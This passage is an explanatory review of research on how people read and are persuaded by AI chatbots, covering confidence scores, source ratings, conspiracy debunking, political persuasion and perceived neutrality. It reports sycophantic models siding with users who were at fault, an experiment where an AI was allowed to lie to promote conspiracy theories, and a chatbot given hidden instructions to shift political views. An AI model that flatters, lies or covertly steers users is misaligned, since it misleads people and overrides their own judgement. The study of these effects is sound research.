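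Even a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead people who misread it. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. The score is meant to help people decide what to check, but one interviewee believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

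The most encouraging result for highlighting comes from an older experiment with a much weaker model, GPT-3. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose one car from each of several pairs for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. For the last pair, the AI's first answer usually contained a wrong figure. The right car was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain text, 53% of those who saw low-confidence figures highlighted in red, and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence figures highlighted in green. On the easier pairs, where the AI was usually right, people did about equally well with or without highlighting.

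The red figures seem to have worked by prompting people to search again. Among those who began by asking the AI for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 followed up when they saw the highlighted error, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous pair. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 followed up each time. But the researchers had arranged for later searches to return the correct figures, so checking was unusually useful. Checking also took extra time, although Aral and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that highlighting doesn't slow people down.

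Li and Aral's results for highlighting are less promising. They marked statements in orange if they found conflicting evidence online, and in green if a valid reference supported the statement. This lowered average trust by 0.16 points, and using orange alone lowered it by a further 0.34. Some of that drop may have been justified, since the orange statements were disputed. But people who saw the colours also spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw plain text, so the colours don't seem to have made them read more carefully. In the car experiment, by contrast, the answer could depend on a figure marked in red, and people could immediately search for it again. Highlighting probably helps most when it marks a specific, important claim that the reader can easily check.

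### Showing disagreement

People can sometimes catch an error when an answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 wrong explanations contained accidental contradictions. For example, one of Theta's answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But no right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions would lead people to reject right answers.

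A chatbot could answer a question twice and, if the answers differ, show the user both and point out where they disagree. Kalai and colleagues had a model abstain in that case. Comparing answers would miss any error the model makes both times, so the chatbot shouldn't present agreement as proof that an answer is right.

Showing disagreement between sources may be more useful, because readers can learn from it about the subject as well as the model. Aral and colleagues propose badges for contested claims. Warren and colleagues tested written warnings, such as "not all the sources I checked agree", alongside source icons. These had no clear advantage over other signs of low confidence, but they appeared whether or not the sources disagreed, and didn't explain the disagreement. On rent control, "two studies found higher average rents and one found no change" would be much more informative. A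 badge could also create false balance if a single poor source were enough to mark a claim as contested.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Asking people to commit to an answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's. If the two differ, they know at least one is wrong. Bo and colleagues had every participant answer first, partly because they thought showing the advice straight away could artificially increase over-reliance, so their experiment can't show how much answering first helps. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people show less brain activity when they use AI from the start than when they work alone first, but this doesn't show whether people who work alone first accept fewer wrong answers.

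The hints in Bo and colleagues' study also forced people to think and helped them stick with their own judgement when it was right, but they took significantly more time. Both methods suit a student practising for an exam better than someone who doesn't know when a local election is. A person who must guess first might also become attached to the guess and reject a correct answer. For ordinary questions, it may be more practical to ask users to commit to an answer only when they already have a view, for example by asking what they expect the evidence on rent control to show before presenting it.

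### Paying people to think

Holstein and colleagues offer a simple model of why people paid for results may follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a worker earns γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one, and working the answer out alone costs effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the worker with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, the expected earnings are

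- accepting the AI's answer: *P*<sub>AI</sub>γ − (1 − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)β
- working alone: *P*<sub>H</sub>γ − (1 − *P*<sub>H</sub>)β − λ

The worker does at least as well by accepting whenever

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a worker gains 10p for each right answer, loses 10p for each wrong one, and is right 80% of the time when working alone. If the worker counts the effort of working alone as a 2p loss, doing so is worth 4p per answer on average. Accepting the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time is worth 5p. The worker is better off accepting answers from any AI that is right more than 70% of the time, even though the worker alone is right 80% of the time. Raising the stakes or making checking easier narrows the gap between those two percentages.

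Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is a reasonable choice for the worker, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. It becomes a problem when errors harm someone else, such as a patient or a newspaper's readers. An employer could then remove the bias by paying the worker a bonus of θ = λ/*P*<sub>H</sub>, which is 2.5p in this example, for each right answer they reach alone.

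To test bonuses, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed 3p bonus for right answers they worked out themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Changing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
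| Accepted the AI's answer where people are usually better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI is usually better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy where people are usually better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus encouraged cheating. Participants often chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer, and some admitted doing it for the money. The changing bonus focused people's effort on the photographs where they had most to add. It also made them accept the AI's answer less often where the AI was better. Their accuracy on those photographs didn't fall, perhaps because many still gave the AI's answer after choosing to work alone.

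The one-percentage-point gain in overall accuracy is weak evidence. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but a study with 60 people per group normally couldn't detect a difference that small. The changing bonus also slowed people down, so they gave fewer right answers overall. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus.

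Classifying photographs is also very different from asking a chatbot a question. Nobody pays people at home to check answers, and to pay for good checking, an employer would need to know which answers were right and when the AI was likely to fail. Designers can still apply the model. They can't pay users, but they can make answers easier to check, for instance by putting the supporting passage beside the claim.

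### Reliability ratings for sources

Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has shown subscribers reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In one example from NewsGuard (2026), ChatGPT cited TASS, a Russian state news agency, on Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displayed a warning with the agency's score of 15 out of 100. NewsGuard says that journalists rate each site on nine criteria and describe its ownership, financing and record.

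A label like this could help where a site's name reveals little. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited a partisan site made to look like local news, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Chatbots can provide this context themselves, as ChatGPT did when it traced petition figures to Chinese state media in NPR's test, but NewsGuard's results suggest that they rarely do this for these sites.

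NewsGuard profits if people believe that chatbots use bad sources and that its ratings solve the problem. It publishes audits of chatbots, sells the ratings, and in June launched its own chatbot, which NewsGuard (2026) says uses only publishers its journalists have vetted. This financial interest is a good reason to want an outside test, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong. NewsGuard's announcement of the extension cites no evidence that the scores change which answers people accept. NewsGuard's terms also prohibit using the extension for research, which makes independent testing harder.

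Even accurate ratings describe the publisher, not the claim. In the NewsBench test, Claude had the best sources but made the most false claims. A high score could also strengthen the habit of trusting an answer because it cites a respected outlet. A proper test would show high and low scores beside both right and wrong answers. The labels would fail if they led people to reject more wrong answers that cited propaganda sites but accept more wrong answers that cited respected newspapers.

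## Can AI sources correct false beliefs and reduce hostility?

Researchers have tested whether AI information sources can correct false beliefs, make political opponents less hostile, and help people resolve quarrels. Success at one has not reliably led to success at the others.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that conspiracy beliefs had resisted evidence because the evidence was too general, rather than because the beliefs meet emotional needs, as many psychologists have assumed. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their reasons. An AI summarised each person's belief in a statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by answering those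 particular reasons, and the person rated the statement again. Belief fell by about 20% on average, including among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched, and was still lower two months later.

Most other methods reduce conspiracy beliefs less. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 273 results from 27,996 people across all types of intervention. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes the reductions as modest.

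Later trials confirm that the AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) held the conversations within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested the conversations on conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

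| Conspiracy theories | Fall in belief compared with control group (points out of 100) | In standard deviations (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Any the participant believed | 13.1 | 0.88 |
| The Trump shooting | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| The Kirk shooting | 7.5 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 | 7.9 | 0.63 |

The points are easier to compare than the SDs. The COVID-19 and Kirk results are almost the same in points but very different in SDs because the researchers used different divisors. The Kirk trial divided by how much people's first ratings varied, while the COVID-19 figure matches dividing by how much people's ratings changed. In all these trials, ratings fell by 7 to 13 points and most believers still believed. Even in the most successful trial, 23% of those who had leaned towards thinking their theory was true ended up leaning towards thinking it was false, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

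### Which ingredient does the work?

*Just the Facts* also reports an experiment that tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. It included 1,290 believers and used GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
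| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse. Without evidence, the AI turned to analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so smaller effects of tone or framing may have gone unnoticed. The last version removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

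In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a single AI message responding to the person's reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue, lowering belief by 11.8 points compared with 14.6. A generic list of facts did little. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, belief fell only about a point more among participants who read a list of what was publicly known than among those who discussed something irrelevant. People seem to need a response to their own reasons, even if they can't reply to it.

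The Trump trial is a hard test of this explanation because very little was known about the gunman's motives. The AI relied less on evidence than it had with older theories and more on urging caution, for example by pointing out that missing information isn't proof of a cover-up. That is good advice, but the AI had instructions to reduce belief in a conspiracy before investigators had finished their work. Some conspiracies are real, so an AI with those instructions could talk people out of a correct suspicion. It would be safer to instruct it to explain what the evidence supports so far.

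False claims can also persuade, so an operator can't assume that a persuasive answer is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and came away with more trust in AI. But arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the false arguments.

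It's less clear whether it matters that the arguments come from an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for other unsupported ideas. In the COVID-19 trial, however, belief still fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, but by about 13 when they thought it was a person. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on health.

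### Correcting a belief or teaching a skill

The best evidence that corrections last comes from the original conspiracy experiment. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) provides further evidence, from misconceptions about psychology. Compared with people who had a neutral chat with an AI, those who discussed their misconception with one believed it 37 points less afterwards, and those who read a textbook passage refuting it believed it 27 points less. Two months later, the study found no reliable difference between the AI and the textbook, but a re-analysis, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), shows that the AI's lead had hardly shrunk. It was still about 8 points, and whether that is statistically reliable depends on how strict a test one uses.

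A conversation that corrects one belief doesn't seem to teach people to spot the next falsehood. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested this with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The falsehoods were real photographs with misleading captions. A chatbot led some participants through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, and asked them questions before giving its verdict. Others got links, a written explanation or no help.

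The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true captions from false ones by about 0.10 SD, a small gain but the largest of the three methods. All three methods made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, when everyone had to judge without help, the advantages were gone. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group that never got help, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India this happened even with claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues think people trusted the verdict instead of learning how to reach it.

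*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a similar result. Its 67 participants judged news more accurately while using the AI, but four weeks later, without it, they did worse than at the start. The study is small, but together with the larger one it suggests that anyone who wants people to check claims for themselves will have to teach that skill separately.

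The evidence is mixed on whether corrections spread to related beliefs. Two months after the Trump shooting, police found another gunman on Trump's property. People who had already taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new incident. But the follow-up to the Kirk trial found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting and only a small reduction in general conspiracy beliefs.

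### Political views can soften without hostility falling

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether people who move closer to their opponents' position also like them better. The two trials involved Americans who didn't already hold the middle position on a seven-point scale.

In the first, 811 people discussed US support for Ukraine with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For half of them, the AI had hidden instructions to move them to the middle option, "keep the current level of support". On average, this half ended up 0.39 points closer to that option than the control group did. Most people didn't move at all, but the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%. The effect was still detectable a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

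The control group's chatbot had instructions to leave people feeling validated and more confident in their opinions, so the trial compares a chatbot that moderates views with one that reinforces them. Some of the difference between the two groups could come from the reinforcement, although the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group didn't change.

Hostility barely changed. Walter asked people how they felt about others with very different opinions, whether those others shared their moral values, and how well they could understand them. Only the answers about understanding improved.

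The second trial, on immigration, included 838 people and compared the AI with written arguments and with human persuaders who could earn a dollar for changing someone's mind. Views moved slightly towards the middle in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, and the written arguments did at least as well as the AI. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the movement may just reflect people answering differently the second time.

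The AI had some advantages over the alternatives. People enjoyed the conversation more, and it was the only method that made them more likely to think their opponents shared their moral values, though by just 3 points out of 100. The human conversations and the written arguments both left people feeling less able to understand the other side. But when participants could share a dollar with someone who disagreed with them, they gave 20 to 25 cents whichever method they had used.

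*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in two larger experiments, one on immigration and one on politics in schools. GPT-4 argued against participants' views in a generic message, a message tailored to their background, or one of two kinds of conversation. Views moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive than the generic message.

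They also asked whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, people's views changed but their respect for opponents didn't. On schools, respect rose only among those who had a conversation, perhaps because many of the AI's arguments on that subject were about tolerating differences. Similarly, the Kirk trial reduced conspiracy beliefs but not support for political violence, which was already so low that it could not fall much further.

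This makes some sense, since a landlord might persuade a tenant that rent control has costs without persuading the tenant that landlords are decent people. An operator that wants to reduce hostility probably has to address what people think of each other as well as what they think of the policy.

### Helping people talk to each other

AI can also assist a conversation between people instead of arguing with one of them. Argyle and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI assistance improved the tone of heated political conversations. People's respect for the other side rose, even though their policy views came no closer together. Together with the persuasion experiments, this suggests that respect and agreement can change independently.

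Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator designed to help small groups agree on political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often converged after the discussion. The best statements reflected the majority's position while taking account of the minority's objections.

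A mediator of this kind has an advantage over a persuasive chatbot because it draws the common ground from what group members have written, and they can reject the result. But it can work only with the group's views. A statement on rent control that satisfied five sitting tenants might ignore everyone still looking for a flat, and all five could endorse it even if it contained a factual mistake. Agreement on a statement also doesn't show that people will treat each other better afterwards.

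### What flattery does to a quarrel

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about their own disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 leading models take the user's side. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had voted that they had. On average, the models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

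They then ran two experiments to test how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an AI reply that either supported their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had made the AI either about as sycophantic as commercial models or not sycophantic.

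| Difference between sycophantic and other AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the conflict included apologising, putting the situation right or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where willingness to repair differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Any effect from one conversation is notable here, because people knew far more about their own quarrels than the AI did.

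The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. People also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so training on user approval would favour sycophancy.

Each experiment compared a flattering AI with a franker one, and none included a group that got no advice. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or it may have had no effect while the franker AI made them more willing. The second explanation would mean that an AI can encourage people to make amends. The researchers also measured only intentions, so nobody knows how many participants went on to apologise.

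Repairing a relationship isn't always the right outcome. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts, and most readers of the imagined ones thought the user was in the wrong. A chatbot gets only one side of the story, so it usually can't tell whether a tenant owes the landlord an apology or has good reason to complain. It can still ask what the landlord might say and leave the tenant to decide what to do.

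### Who chooses the goal?

Most users would want an AI to correct a false belief about the moon landing, since people who ask a factual question generally want the truth. Moving people towards the political centre is harder to justify. In an earlier draft of the paper, Walter calls the choice of the middle position "debatable" and contrasts it with conspiracy theories, where science supports one answer. Walter defends the choice on the grounds that people tend to favour the status quo and that the middle position was the most popular answer before the trial screened out those who held it.

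However, popularity and familiarity don't make a position right. Someone who thinks Ukraine needs far more help isn't making a factual mistake. The middle option was also defined by the current level of support, so if the government had doubled its aid the day before the trial, the AI would have argued for twice as much. As Fisher and colleagues' objection to neutrality implies, steering people towards moderation is persuasion on the moderates' behalf, even if the arguments are true and the purpose is to reduce hostility.

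It also matters who runs the system. Walter suggests that public institutions such as the Library of Congress or Germany's civic education agency could offer it, and warns that hostile states could use the same techniques to divide people. But a public institution has a stake in the outcome when the AI promotes the government's current policy as the reasonable middle. For example, a city council that passed a rent cap would benefit from a chatbot that moves tenants and landlords towards accepting it.

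One reply is that persuasion can be legitimate if people know about it and choose it. We accept persuasion from mediators and debating partners on these terms. The campaign group Braver Angels, which Walter cites as an example of related work, offers its members an AI for practising difficult political conversations. Members know what the tool is for and can stop using it. Walter's participants knew they would discuss politics with an AI, but they couldn't see its instructions to change their minds.

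Telling people that an AI will try to change their minds doesn't seem to stop it from doing so. When Costello and colleagues told participants this, belief in their conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. The disclosure may have weakened the effect, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points smaller to 2.5 points larger than in the standard version. The result may not carry over to political opinions, where people have more reason to resent an attempt to persuade them.

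A warning doesn't protect people much if they remain persuadable after it, as they did in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Disclosure is useful mainly because it lets people refuse the conversation, so it needs to come beforehand and with a real alternative, such as an ordinary answer to the same question. A notice in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

Fewer people will benefit if they can choose whether to use these chatbots. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) raises the worry that entrenched believers may not want to talk to a chatbot that disputes their beliefs. The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few dropped out when they learned this, but they were paid. The angriest partisans may be just as reluctant to use a chatbot that offers to moderate their views.

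More people might use an AI that only offered to explain why a reasonable person might disagree with them, without trying to move them to any particular position. Understanding was the only measure of hostility that improved in Walter's Ukraine trial, and a tenant who firmly supports rent control can still want to know how a landlord thinks.

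## Does looking neutral make an AI source more persuasive?

When an AI talks someone out of a false belief, it may succeed purely because of its arguments, or partly because the person thinks a machine has no side to defend. Perceived neutrality is users' belief that a source takes no side, whether or not that is true. If much of AI's influence depends on this belief, AI could lose much of that influence if politicians convince people that chatbots are biased, and some are already trying to.

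Three claims are easily confused: that people see AI as neutral, that this belief makes AI more persuasive, and that AI would stay persuasive without it. Each can be true or false separately. A tenant might think ChatGPT is impartial about rent control but change their mind only because of a study it mentioned, in which case its perceived impartiality did not persuade them.

### Do people think AI takes no side?

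Many regular users of chatbots see them as neutral. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on CNTI's 53 interviews in the US and India. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion". Some people used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, apparently without considering that the models had learned largely from that media. Others worried about bias in chatbots, but neither group knew much about how chatbots produce their answers. CJR reports that the 20 people Hagar interviewed also described AI as less biased than news publishers.

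The wider public is more doubtful. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news. *Poll* (2026), from 660 AM The Answer, reports a June survey in which 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. Neither question separates neutrality from accuracy, so someone who expects AI to make mistakes without being biased would also report low trust.

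Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a more direct test by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed Americans how leading models answered contentious political questions and asked whether each answer was slanted. In late summer 2025, people on average saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini, and the strongest in Grok. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers better.

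People can therefore notice a slant when asked to look for one. In ordinary use nobody asks them to, which may be why so many interviewees thought of chatbots as neutral. That belief seems common among regular users but is far from universal.

### Measuring a belief and changing it

One way to test whether such beliefs matter is to ask people about them and see whose attitudes change. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health questions. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards whichever summary people saw, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Several of the effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. For example, the summaries that emphasised benefits changed attitudes detectably only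 among people whose trust was above a certain level.

The researchers randomly assigned the summaries but couldn't randomly assign trust in AI, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade. The summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who were less familiar with the issue. If people who trusted AI also tended to know less about these issues, trust would appear to make the summaries more persuasive even if it had no effect.

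Another problem arises when researchers ask people how objective an AI was after it has tried to persuade them. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate either government surveillance or social media with an AI that argued against their position. In three of the four experimental groups, people who rated the AI as more objective had also moved further towards its view. But being persuaded could have caused the higher ratings, since people who have just changed their minds have a good reason to call the other side's arguments fair.

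To rule out these explanations, researchers have to change the belief in one randomly chosen group and compare that group with another. Liu and colleagues also did something similar, telling some participants that the AI was American and others that it was Chinese, although everyone was talking to GPT-4o. Before the debate, people who thought it was Chinese trusted its goodwill and integrity less. Overall, participants moved about ten points out of 100 towards the AI's position, with no detectable difference between the two labels.

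This shows that people can distrust an AI's intentions and still accept its arguments. It doesn't settle whether perceived neutrality matters, because the Chinese label had no detectable effect on how objective the AI seemed to people.

### An attack on ChatGPT's neutrality

Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, challenged the belief directly in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

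The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions before the conversation. The table shows how much their agreement with the mistaken belief then fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What people read first | Fall in agreement | Loss compared with reading nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| A general note that AI can be biased and that developers try to reduce this | About 1.2 | None detected |
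| A warning that ChatGPT's training text leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| A stronger warning that also links OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

For the strongest warning, the researchers used accurate information about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as evidence that he favoured the participant's opponents. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

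The strong warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Without a warning, 34.4% of people ended up either agreeing with the economists or no longer agreeing with the mistaken belief. After the strong warning, 22.1% did, about a third fewer. The effect didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, or between strong and weak partisans. It also didn't depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand.

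The 28% figure is less certain than the experiment's main finding. Its plausible range is 16% to 40%, and the calculation is only right if persuasion caused the whole 1.20-point fall in the group without a warning. The researchers selected people because they agreed with a mistaken belief, and such people tend to give a slightly less extreme answer the second time even if nothing has persuaded them. Every group had a conversation, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it was 0.30 points, ChatGPT's real effect was 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with one, a loss of 38%. The drift should be the same in both groups, so it doesn't affect the 0.34-point gap between them.

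Results based on these warnings may also understate how much people's beliefs about a source's bias matter. Between 20% and 24% of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards what sort of bias, if any, the researchers had told them about, and a warning that people forget or ignore can't do much to change how they see the source.

### What the conversations show

People could have resisted a suspect source by making less effort, dismissing what it told them or arguing back. To find out which they did, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words people wrote and had a language model compare the conversations in pairs. The model picked the more argumentative person in each pair, judging by whether they disputed claims, demanded justification or offered counterarguments. In a separate round, it picked the more dismissive person. The researchers used about 30 comparisons per conversation to score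 each person on both measures.

People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive or losing interest. The researchers think the warning made people defend their party's side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. That is plausible, but people might also have been responding sensibly to the warning. Someone who learns that an adviser earns a commission will probably ask harder questions, whatever their politics. It is impossible to tell from the transcripts which explanation is right, because ChatGPT defended the economists' view in every conversation. An experiment in which it sometimes argued for a false claim could show whether warned people argue more with everything or mainly with weak arguments.

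People who read the strong version of the warning also found ChatGPT less persuasive afterwards (by 0.31 SD), were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions (0.20 SD) and had slightly less trust in AI chatbots generally (0.10 SD). The drop in willingness could matter as much as the 28%, because the researchers paid their participants to complete the conversation, while a suspicious user at home can close the window. In the Reuters Institute's survey, getting news from chatbots was several times more common among people who trusted them, and trust and use were more closely related for chatbots than for social media. Some of that relationship must come from people who learned to trust chatbots by using them. But a chatbot with a bad reputation could well lose more influence because people stop using it than because it persuades its remaining users less.

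### Argument or reputation?

People who had just read the strong warning that ChatGPT favoured their opponents argued with it, but their agreement still fell by 0.86 points, 72% as much as it fell without a warning. ChatGPT's arguments themselves probably caused much of the change.

Experiments that change only the label on the source also suggest that looking neutral doesn't make AI more persuasive. In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues had 1,690 Americans discuss a false or unsupported belief of theirs with GPT-4o. The researchers told some people they were talking to ChatGPT, some an expert, and others a fellow participant who disagreed with them. People became less certain of their belief in all three groups, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. The expert label worked better than the fellow participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not. If people gave AI extra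 credit for having no side, the ChatGPT label should have worked better too.

Two other studies also found that labels made little difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages, and Boissin and colleagues tested conversations about conspiracy theories. In the COVID-19 trial, however, belief fell more when people thought they were talking to a person, which suggests that an AI label can make a source less persuasive.

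Goel and colleagues also asked people how objective they thought AI was, and the answers didn't predict how much ChatGPT persuaded them. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's Leiden experiment, which changed that belief instead of only measuring it. Other differences between people could have hidden a real effect in Goel and colleagues' earlier study.

The two results may also be compatible. Most people in the Leiden control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so the warnings mostly gave people a reason to see it as an opponent, rather than making them doubt a firm belief that it was neutral. Looking neutral may make an AI source little more persuasive, even though looking like the other party's tool makes it less persuasive. The general note about bias fits this explanation, since it named no side and had no effect. So does *Countering AI-generated misinformation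 with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, in which a message meant to raise trust in AI didn't change how much a misleading AI-generated article influenced people.

The best hint that looking neutral makes an AI source more persuasive comes from *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025). In the study, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw labels from Ground News, which classifies news by political leaning, and a third group saw those labels reversed.

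Hoq and colleagues found that, despite what their paper's title suggests, Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. But the labels worked much less well on conservatives, and people discounted them when a headline leaned away from their own politics. ChatGPT's verdicts had a more even effect across the political spectrum. Hoq and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw ChatGPT as more neutral, but they measured opinions of the headlines, not of ChatGPT. The labels also gave different information from the verdicts. Placing a story on the left or right reminds readers of their own politics, which a verdict on its accuracy needn't do. A fairer test would show people the same verdict and change only whether it came from ChatGPT or a human organisation.

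### A warning about motives

General warnings can work if they mention someone's intention to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. In most cases the AI argued against the person's initial opinion.

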